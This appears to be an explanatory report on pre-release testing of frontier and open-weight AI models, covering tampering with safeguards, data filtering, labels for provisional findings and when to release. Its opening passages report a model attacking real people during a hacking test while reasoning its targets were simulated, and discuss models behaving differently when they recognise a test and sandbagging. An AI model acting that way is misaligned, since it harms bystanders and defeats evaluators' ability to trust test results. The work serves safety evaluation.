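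When a model recognises that it is being tested, good results lose much more of their value as evidence than bad ones. Evaluators learn little from its good behaviour about how it will behave when it sees no sign of a test, but bad behaviour is harder to dismiss. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

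Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of the test. METR raised a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, since OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It added that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle this without deep access to the developer's systems.

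The same problem could affect tests of ability if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The EU's Code of Practice calls for elicitation methods that make this less likely, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. None of this shows that sandbagging is common in tests of dangerous abilities. But a model that failed on purpose whenever it recognised a test could fail all 5,840 attempts in the earlier example and still succeed at the same task for a criminal who downloaded it.

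## Testing the model with its safeguards removed

Evaluators often test a model as its developer built it, but anyone who downloads the weights can alter the model before using it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares original and altered versions of gpt-oss, the open-weight model the company released in August 2025. On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the original scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to improve at biology, and the copy scored higher than the company's estimate for human experts. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs the altered copy's score because users can make a similar copy.

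### Why refusal rates say little about open weights

A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Developers like to publish it because it is easy to measure and compare. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied an open-weight model with 501 billion weights, states in its opening summary that Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those numbers are useful to a business that wants to run Beam unaltered for its customers, but they don't measure what Beam could do for someone who had removed its refusals. Reflection AI also had outside firms test Beam before release, including Irregular, which tested its hacking ability, and that ability remains when the refusals are removed.

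Removing refusals is easy and common. Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, said in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that by late 2025 Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models whose safeguards people had deliberately removed.

Most users of those 7,000 models never had to alter anything. Tse and colleagues sort potential attackers into four groups. Ordinary users run a model as it is, with tools others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single machine, and professional teams can rework it more thoroughly. Well-resourced actors have about as much money, data and expertise as the company that built it. If one professional team removes a model's safeguards and shares the result, every ordinary user can download it. Fewer people can misuse the largest models privately, because even running them requires expensive hardware.

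Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most capable version a well-resourced actor could produce by fine-tuning it. The developer of a hosted model can reasonably judge the whole service, including its filters and monitoring. So a level of hacking ability that is acceptable in a hosted model might be unacceptable in an open one.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer tries, before release, to make its model as dangerous as a malicious user could. OpenAI published the first example with gpt-oss. It assumed an attacker who had machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI fine-tuned a nearly finished version of the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

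OpenAI tested gpt-oss for biology and hacking risks. It did not test for a third danger it tracks, AI systems improving themselves, because it thought the model was far from a worrying level and that a little extra training would not change this.

OpenAI first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The company then tried to make the model better at dangerous work. For biology, OpenAI trained it with a web browser and specialist data, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task on which it trailed human experts most. For hacking, OpenAI trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

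OpenAI compared the results with those of three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. It also compared them with those of its own closed model o3, using a version without refusals for the biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

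On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical know-how that textbooks tend to leave out, and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but mostly by small margins. It matched Kimi K2 on practical know-how, slightly beat DeepSeek's model at finding mistakes in procedures, and did not differ significantly from any of its three rivals on the written questions about biological threats. But both the altered and the original gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models on a new test built from 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had written from their own work and that were not available online.

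SecureBio ran four further biology tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

Training for hacking raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking task, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access seldom helped. The altered model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon. OpenAI tried several other ways to raise the scores, but none added more than four percentage points.

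OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models but would not advance them substantially. This contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open-weight models supports that conclusion fairly well. OpenAI had altered only its own model, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Where an unaltered rival still matched it on a test, releasing gpt-oss could have added little of the capability that test measured. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because OpenAI, which wanted to release gpt-oss, had also set the "High" threshold and decided that o3 fell below it. The threshold was also close, since OpenAI had treated another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology in July 2025.

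Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Their training sets were small and included no real software flaws still unknown to defenders. They gave the model simple tools, and most of their tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They also warn that successive releases could each add a small risk and together make highly dangerous abilities public, so developers should assess a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds.

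### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

In 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines assessed two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before publishing them. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests, outside tests and a fine-tuning study.

The internal tests fell into three groups. The first tested for dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, including whether the models could apply it in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of harmful requests, some involving tool use. The third paired harmful prompts with innocent ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Thinking Machines reports that both models performed in line with other open-weight models.

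Four outside organisations had early access to the models. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules on model behaviour, and Handshake AI tested how the models treated vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research, which had declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year, looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models recognised when they were being tested. None found an ability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed, and those that examined safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker.

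Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them for dangerous abilities. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond those models, which is a claim about marginal risk, not total risk.

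This was a less demanding test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training its models to stop refusing, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at biology and hacking. An attacker who trained Inkling on specialist data might therefore make it more capable than the version the company tested. The announcement gives no scores, names no comparison models and does not say how long the outside testers had, so readers cannot tell how close any of the results were. Using four outside testers is still a strength, particularly as each covered a different kind of harm.

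Few developers do anything comparable. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, proposes four evaluation practices suited to open-weight models. Of the 37 model families it checked, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four and most met none.

Tests of altered models are especially rare. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models omitted such tests. They knew of only one of these models, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since done the same for Inkling. Developers may run tests that they don't publish, but outsiders can't use those results to decide whether to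 trust a release.

### How long trained safeguards last

Developers could worry less about altered models if they could build safeguards that survived alteration. Researchers measure this durability partly by counting how many fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands, because more steps mean more work for an attacker. In each step, the training software shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly.

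People who invent a safeguard often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same kinds of safeguard, the best last only several hundred training steps. Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Examples and steps are different units, so the figures can't be compared directly. But independent attackers also try methods that the inventors did not, and a safeguard that resists one form of tampering often fails against another.

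In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. They searched for the most effective settings for each pairing of model and attack, as a determined attacker would. They then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully, specifically and convincingly they complied. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. At least one attack raised each model's score above 0.74, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that researchers had trained to resist attack.

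The limit on lost ability matters because tampering can damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, some models seemed very harmful but might have been too impaired to give practical help. Even with the limit, a high score shows that a model will answer convincingly, not that its instructions would work. The models tested also had no more than eight billion weights, far fewer than Kimi K3. Larger models probably pose a greater danger once altered, as Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models.

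Casper co-wrote the RAND review, the open-problems paper and *TamperBench*, so these are not three independent judgments. But the *TamperBench* software is public, so a developer that believes its own safeguards are stronger can run the same attacks on them.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Companies often fine-tune an open-weight model on their own harmless data, such as customer enquiries, and this alone can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A refusal rate measured before release may therefore be wrong for the fine-tuned model.

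Another approach, called unlearning, is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning methods have tended to hide the knowledge instead, and that a small amount of further training can bring it back. An evaluator who tests the model only without further training could easily conclude that the knowledge is gone when it is still there.

### Filtering the training data

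An attacker can't recover dangerous knowledge that a model never learned, so some developers remove hazardous documents from the data before training a model. The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford University, who filtered out material related to biological threats. Casper, who worked on the study, says the resulting models resisted tampering about ten times better than models with earlier safeguards added after training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

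Later reviews still rank filtering among the most durable defences for open weights. Tse and colleagues cite several studies in which filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models patched after training, without doing worse on unrelated tasks. But this durability is relative, since even several thousand steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues. Finding suitable training data might be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing power, but nobody has established how hard.

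Filtering also does not stop a user from supplying the missing information. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A model with no background in a subject may use such documents less well than one trained on them, just as a beginner searches the literature less well than an expert. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this in large models. Evaluators should therefore give a filtered model access to documents and the web before concluding it is safe.

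The approach works best when developers can remove a whole area of science. It has worked poorly for narrower scientific topics and for general habits such as toxic language. Hacking is even harder to address this way because attackers and defenders rely on much of the same knowledge. A model trained without examples of exploited software flaws would probably be worse at finding flaws to fix.

OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. This is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because half as much biology text is still a great deal, but it shows that a developer can't assume its filtering has worked without testing the resulting model.

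Thinking Machines calls filtering training data an open research question. It hopes that much dangerous biology depends on particular findings that a model can learn only from its training data, but acknowledges that a model with good general reasoning might infer what the developer removed. If so, filtering will become less effective as models improve.

Developers have to filter training data before they train the model, so even strong filtering cannot fix a problem found just before release. A developer that discovers dangerous knowledge in its model a week before publishing would have to train the model again.

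### How close a developer can get to the worst case

Testing a model after simulated tampering gives a higher minimum estimate of what someone could extract from it than testing the unaltered model does. A more capable attacker could still extract more, so Tse and colleagues claim too much when they say that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds".

OpenAI was unusually well placed to simulate an attacker. It had the software and staff that had trained gpt-oss, and more computing power than almost any criminal group. A government could match or exceed its budget, and might also have secret data on weapons or software flaws. A small developer may know less about biology or hacking than the people it is worried about, and may have little reason to try hard. Outside testers can reduce both problems if they can fine-tune the model themselves.

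The developer's estimate can also become too low after release, because the weights stay fixed but the tools people use with them improve. Wallace and colleagues list several additions that might have made gpt-oss more capable, including better software for dividing long tasks among several copies of the model, specialist security tools, and further training on the biology documents that OpenAI had removed. They ran their tests in 2025, but someone who downloaded gpt-oss then can use it with tools from 2026.

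More attempts can also raise the danger. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges at least once. A patient attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts in private. An attacker trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably could not, because hundreds of failures would attract attention. How worrying the estimate is therefore depends on which attacker the evaluators have in mind.

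In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that evaluators should describe that attacker before they start testing. The proposed profile covers technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment and infrastructure, money, and time. Settling these in advance would make it harder for a developer to later dismiss successful attackers as unrealistic.

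Developers' safety policies rarely describe an attacker this specifically. Zhang reviewed the policies of twelve companies as of April 2026. Magic, which builds AI for programming, described a talented undergraduate-level computer scientist who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining them, and some described no attacker at all. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published nothing of the kind, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

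An attacker profile can still be misleading if it leaves out help from other people. A novice in biology may not know how to fine-tune a model but can download one that a professional team has altered. To model that novice, evaluators should give the altered model to people with a novice's laboratory skills. Giving them the original model would understate the danger, and giving the altered model to trained biologists would not show what a novice could do with it.

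### What a team can do in a few days

The gpt-oss results suggest that a short test of an altered model can still be worthwhile. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. A team with no time for specialist training might have seen much of that improvement by testing a version without refusals that could search the web. This evidence comes from one model, and a newer one might gain more from specialist training, but this test is a sensible place for a hurried team to start.

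The developer should prepare a version without refusals before evaluation begins. Charnock and colleagues include such a version even in their lowest level of access, and OpenAI's experience shows that a nearly finished model is good enough to start with. Evaluators should first run an ordinary test of ability on both versions. If the one without refusals does much worse, removing the refusals has damaged it, and its failures on dangerous tasks will be weak evidence that the original model can't do them.

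Evaluators should also check whether refusals are affecting the results. Neither the original gpt-oss nor Kimi K3 refused the hacking tasks in their tests. In such cases, evaluators can use the ordinary model and spend the time on longer attempts and better tools. They are more likely to need the altered version for biology, since gpt-oss scored zero on the questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them.

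Ideally, evaluators should also remove the refusals from their comparison model. OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune all its comparison models for dangerous tasks, and a team with a week will certainly lack it too, but removing refusals from one comparison model is a smaller job.

A few days is too short to find out how long a new safeguard would last against determined attackers. Unless the developer has strong independent evidence that its safeguards are durable, evaluators should assume that someone will remove them. They can then spend more time testing the model for dangerous abilities, which a refusal rate does not measure.

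Specialist training of the kind OpenAI gave gpt-oss has to start earlier, probably while the developer is still finishing the model. If nobody has done it, evaluators can report what the model did without its refusals, but they should not call that the worst case. They also need to keep their tests ready to run again, because developers often make material changes to a model's training, tools or release plan in the last days before a launch. Tse and colleagues advise developers to repeat the affected tests after every such change.

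## How to label provisional findings

Evaluators who have had only a few days with a model need to report what they found without making it sound more certain than it is. Drug companies have the same problem after accelerated approval. Researchers who studied their labels found that doctors and patients often miss the uncertainty, especially when the wording is technical or describes a drug's legal status instead of what is still unknown about it.

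### What drug labels say

US regulations require drug labels to describe any uncertainty about a drug's expected benefit. FDA's *Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2019) provides template wording. The label names the early measure behind the approval, such as tumour response rate. Companies can add that nobody has established an improvement in survival or symptoms, and should include a warning that continued approval may depend on a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the company removes or revises these statements. If the FDA withdraws approval for one use of a drug but not others, it can require a statement that there is no good evidence for the withdrawn use.

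The statement about survival and symptoms is optional because the FDA thinks naming the early measure may convey the uncertainty well enough, but its own research gives reason to doubt this. FDA's *Completed Research Projects* describes focus groups with 36 cancer survivors and 36 other adults, few of whom knew terms such as "response rate". Even when given definitions, participants tended to assume that every measure was a version of living longer. The labels are written for doctors, who should understand them better, but companies often reuse the same language in advertising.

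Drug labels also omit many of the uncertainties that the FDA's reviewers recorded. *New cancer drug approvals* (Cherla, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) compared the labels of 52 new cancer drugs with the reviewers' documents, which listed 213 uncertainties about the trials. The labels covered 26% of them, and only 48% of those that the FDA had considered important to its decision.

More information is lost between the label and the public. The FDA checked 26 websites advertising drugs with accelerated approval; 19 disclosed the accelerated approval, and only about nine mentioned that the drug needed further research.

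### What readers understand

The FDA has tested whether simpler wording helps readers understand a drug website. One version of the site used the language of the medical label, and another said "we currently do not know" whether the drug helps people live longer or feel better. According to FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2022), preliminary results suggested that the simpler version improved understanding, but understanding was low overall.

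A plainly worded disclaimer can still leave readers with the wrong idea of the evidence. *Study: Patients may not understand evidentiary differences* (Craven, 2026) reports a survey of 1,597 people who had had cancer. They read that a hypothetical drug had only conditional approval, had "not received full approval" and might be withdrawn at short notice. Even so, 55.8% believed that researchers had tested extensively whether it worked. The disclaimer, which was for a proposed new type of approval, described the drug's status without mentioning the evidence.

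In *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, Cherla tested statements about the evidence itself on 1,105 American adults. One group read that a drug had only been shown to shrink tumours, and that its effect on survival and on how patients feel was unknown. The share of that group willing to take the drug fell from 67.9% to 53.3% after reading this. No group read a neutral statement, so some people may have changed their answer only because the researchers asked twice. A statement that patients had been followed for only a short time made no clear difference. Readers of an AI evaluation may likewise learn little from "ten days of testing" unless the evaluators also state what remains unknown after ten days.

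Patients also depend on doctors to pass the information on. *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices* (Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 509 US physicians. In it, 96% thought patients should definitely or probably be told when a drug's effect on outcomes such as survival is unknown. Yet only half said they usually mention that an approval was based on a surrogate, and 32% did not consider this relevant. The true figures may be worse, since doctors asked about their average colleague gave lower ones.

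### How evaluators and developers word early results

AISI and CAISI stated the limits of their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 alongside the number of runs and the results for comparison models. METR also disclosed how much its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how cheating was scored.

Meta said of Llama 3.1 in 2024 that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that readers cannot tell whether Meta tested the model with its safeguards on or off. Readers also don't know what counted as "meaningful" or how thoroughly Meta searched, since "not detected" would be true after either a thorough search or a brief one.

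Reporting has remained uneven since then. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a review by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did not test for chemical risk. Readers need both facts to know what the results cover. An earlier edition of the review found that Meta gave minimal detail and no numerical results on chemical, biological and similar dangers.

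Numbers are safer than words such as "rarely" or "some". The FDA asked roughly 2,100 consumers and primary care physicians how many people out of 100 they understood by "a few", "some" or "many", and the answers varied widely. An evaluator who writes that a model "rarely" succeeded should expect readers' interpretations to vary widely too.

### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues at the testing organisation FAR.AI want developers to publish two sets of results. The first, from a version of the model that does not refuse requests, estimates what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The second, from the version with safeguards, measures how well those safeguards work.

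*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between what a model knows and what it will help with, using four hosted models. On a multiple-choice test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the others with fewer than 15%.

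The o1 model looks like GPT-4o on knowledge and like the two less knowledgeable models on refusals, so either result alone could mislead someone deciding whether to host o1 or publish its weights. The test was only a demonstration. The researchers had no model versions without safeguards, so they substituted harmless-looking questions, and multiple-choice answers are weak evidence that a model could help make a weapon.

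For open weights, the result without safeguards matters more, but the result with safeguards is still useful to people who run the model unaltered. Publishing both stops a developer from presenting a high refusal rate as evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

Evaluators should also report how often the supposedly unrestricted version refused, because refusals can hide what the model can do. Bowen and colleagues note that Meta described some hacking tests as "without guardrails" although the models kept refusing. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of earlier Claude models without defining the term.

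### Existing reporting standards

Several groups have published standards for what evaluators should disclose. One is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Reed (2025) and two co-authors have used it to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The checklist covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet it by fully describing a weak test.

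The AEF-1 standard covers how outside evaluators work. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it tests versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release. SecureBio also asks for versions without safety training or filters, and discloses which configurations it received. For safeguards, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends shared benchmarks and reporting how often a model wrongly blocks harmless requests. Without a measure of wrongly blocked requests, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

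In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to begin with the test's purpose and the kind of use it is meant to inform. This is particularly important for open weights, since a test meant to inform a hosted launch may be too limited to support publishing the same model's weights.

These standards help specialists judge a full report. Most people who rely on the finding will see only a summary, so evaluators also need to attach a short label stating the finding's main limits.

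### A sample label

Take the earlier example of a ten-day evaluation in which a model failed all 60 attempts at one dangerous task, in this case hacking. The developer could announce:

> Experts spent ten days testing the model and detected no dangerous hacking ability.

The announcement is entirely true. The table gives a fuller label for the same result, with invented details, and lists what a reader might wrongly assume without each entry.

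| Field | Sample label | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim supported | In the conditions below, the model probably succeeds in fewer than one in 20 attempts at one hacking task. We do not know whether other methods would work better, or whether it can do similar tasks. | The model cannot hack. |
| Confidence | No successes in 60 attempts. The 95% upper limit is 4.9% per attempt. At that rate, someone who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. | No successes means no risk. |
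| Exact model version | Model A, release candidate 3, with the file fingerprint listed in the full report. | The result covers later or altered versions. |
| Window | 1–12 February 2027 (ten working days). We used existing tests and had no time to design new ones. | Ten days was enough for a full assessment. |
| Access | Prompts and answers only (AL1), using a version trained not to refuse. It refused none of the 60 attempts. We could not fine-tune it. | The testers could do everything a downloader can. |
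| Elicitation effort | One prompt and one set of tools, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. No specialist training. | The testers got the most out of the model. |
| Comparison models | Model B, already available to download, succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts with the same tools and limits. The difference could be chance. | Model A is less dangerous than existing models, or the task was impossible. |
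| Not tested | Other hacking tasks, chemical and biological weapons, unwanted behaviour, and altered weights. | The model passed tests in these areas. |
| Who tested and who paid | Firm C ran the tests. The developer paid for them and read the report before publication, but could not change it. | The "experts" had no ties to the developer. |
| What would overturn this | A success rate clearly above 5%, either in a repeat of this test or with better tools, longer attempts or altered weights. | The finding is final. |
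| Follow-up | Firm C's head of cyber testing will publish a retest with fine-tuned weights by 30 April 2027. Without it, treat this finding as out of date from that day. | Someone must be checking, and an old result still holds. |

The label starts with the claim because many people will read no further. The sentence beginning "We do not know" belongs beside the claim for the same reason, and it follows the wording that worked best in the drug studies. "Preliminary" alone would describe only the report's status, as the failed disclaimer did for the drug.

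The comparison with Model B shows that the task was possible and that the test could detect success, but not that Model A is weaker. If the two models were equally good, luck alone would produce a split as uneven as three successes to none about a quarter of the time. A developer that announced "our model did worse than one already available" would be claiming more than 120 attempts can support.

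Evaluators should write down what would overturn a provisional finding before they know the follow-up result, and name one person responsible for the follow-up. The finding should have an expiry date so that a late retest weakens it. Otherwise it may stand unchanged, as drug approvals usually do while their confirmatory trials run late.

The confidence entry needs particular care for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues argue that estimates of remaining risk are less certain for these models than for hosted ones, because nobody knows how long an open-weight model's safeguards will last, and that developers should report this extra uncertainty. The 4.9% limit accounts only for chance, so the label lists better methods and altered weights separately.

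### Objections to labels

The label is mainly for the executives deciding on a release, companies building on the model, defenders, and journalists. Many people will ignore it, and criminals who download a model have no reason to read its limitations. Even doctors may struggle with official drug labels, which *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes as "lengthy and difficult to navigate". The evidence from drugs suggests that one clear statement can change some of the intended readers' decisions, while a long document may not.

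The second worry is that a label will make a weak test look official. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* cites research in which many people believed that FDA approval guarantees a drug works or has no serious side effects. Even among the 30 Americans with breast cancer interviewed for *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty in US Cancer Drug Approvals* (Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), few knew that the FDA had more than one approval route.

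A government institute's name on an AI label could have the same effect, and eleven neat entries might make a hurried test seem rigorous. Evaluators can reduce this risk by avoiding words such as "passed", "approved" and "safe", but they probably cannot remove it. If the evidence is too weak to support any useful claim, they would do better to publicly decline to give a finding, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6.

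Labels might also reveal hazardous detail, such as a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public would normally see the main findings, an outline of the methods and the study's limitations. Trusted experts would also see detailed methods and fully specified threats. Specific weaknesses in a model would stay private. Nearly everything in the sample label would fit the public level.

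The Forum adds that the right level for some information may depend on the result. This is reasonable because a failed attack teaches criminals less than a successful one, but it could leave the public with detailed accounts of reassuring tests and only vague accounts of alarming ones. Evaluators can limit this problem by publishing the same fields whatever they find. If an entry is too dangerous to publish, they can say that they withheld it and who has seen it. The Forum's members have commercial reasons to keep bad results private, so they should not decide alone what to withhold.

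### Keeping the label with the weights

When the FDA orders a company to change a drug's label, new packs carry the new wording, but a model's developer can change the label only on its own download page. People who download an altered copy from someone else see whatever description that person wrote. That description may omit the original label or repeat it unchanged, even though it no longer describes the altered model.

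If evaluators showed that the original model could carry out an attack, an altered copy probably can too, unless the changes damaged it. If the original failed, a copy might still succeed, because someone may have trained it to. A warning should therefore apply to every derivative model, while a reassuring result should apply only to the version evaluators tested.

A file fingerprint on the label identifies the exact model file that the evaluators tested. It is a short code calculated from the whole file, and changing even one weight changes the code. Anyone with a copy of the model can recalculate the code and compare it with the label to check that they have the same file. A mismatch shows that the file has changed but not whether the change matters, since even compressing the model to fit on a smaller computer alters the code.

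The developer should put the label in the same folder as the weights so that people who copy the whole folder copy the label too. The label should link to a web page with the latest findings. Hosting sites could display the original model's warnings on the pages of known derivatives. A licence could require people to keep the label, but would do little to stop someone who was already breaking it.

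Nobody appears to have measured how often safety findings stay with copied or altered models. The drug websites are only a rough guide, and the rate for models may be lower. Those companies were advertising their own products under regulatory supervision, and only about a third told readers that the evidence was unfinished. People who repost model weights often have no such supervision, and those who removed the safeguards on purpose have little reason to pass on a warning.

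## Deciding whether to release, release in stages or wait

After a pre-release evaluation, a developer can publish the model's weights, widen access in stages or hold the model back. A developer that waits can still publish next month, but it cannot undo publication. Economists showed in the 1970s that keeping a choice open has its own value, which a plain comparison of expected benefits and harms leaves out.

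### The value of waiting

A government that preserves a valley this year can still build a dam there next year, but it cannot restore the valley once the dam has flooded it. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it for now lets the government use that knowledge later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher called this advantage quasi-option value in a 1974 paper on whether to develop natural areas. In the same year, the economist Claude Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible projects too often. Neither result depends on the planner disliking risk.

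The same reasoning applies to publishing weights. Let *B* be the benefit of release to everyone, *H* the harm if the model is dangerous, and *p* the chance that it is. Then:

Value of releasing now = *B* − *pH*

The developer could instead run a further test and publish only if the test raises no alarm. Let *s* be the share of dangerous models that the test catches, *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, and *D* the cost of the delay:

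Value of testing first = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* + *p*(1 − *s*)(*B* − *H*) − *D*

The first part is the benefit from safe models that pass. The second part is the benefit and harm from dangerous models that the test misses. A model that fails is not released and counts as zero.

For illustration, suppose *B* = 100, *H* = 2,000, *s* = 0.7, *f* = 0.1, *D* = 10 and *p* = 4%. Releasing now is worth 100 − 80 = 20, and testing first is worth 86.4 − 22.8 − 10 = 53.6. The table shows how the best choice changes with the inputs.

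| Change to the example | Release now | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 53.6 | Test first |
| The chance of danger is 1% | 80 | 73.4 | Release now |
| The chance of danger is 15% | −200 | −19 | Keep the weights private |
| The test catches only 20% of dangerous models | 20 | 15.6 | Release now |
| A recall could avert 90% of the harm | 92 | 75.2 | Release now |

The last row shows why the same model can be fit to host but not to publish. If the developer can withdraw the model before it does most of its damage, a 4% chance that it is dangerous is acceptable and the test isn't worth the delay. Otherwise, testing first is worth more than twice as much as releasing at once.

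Even when testing is the right choice, most of its alarms are false. Out of 1,000 models like the one in the example, 40 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 28 of them along with 96 safe ones. A model that failed the test would probably be safe, but releasing it would still be the wrong choice, because a 23% chance of losing 2,000 far outweighs a gain of 100.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something that could change its decision or if defenders use the extra time. In the example, a test has to catch about a quarter of dangerous models to be worth running, and a hurried test with a low token limit might not catch that many.

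The developer can usually estimate the cost of delay from its own sales and its rivals' plans, but the chance of danger is much harder to estimate. The two options are equally good when the chance of danger is about 1.5%, and no evaluator can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance. The size of the harm is at least as uncertain, and if it were ten times larger, the break-even chance would fall to about 0.14%. Nobody knows what share of dangerous models a given test catches, either. The calculation is too uncertain to settle the decision, but people who disagree can use it to find which input they disagree about.

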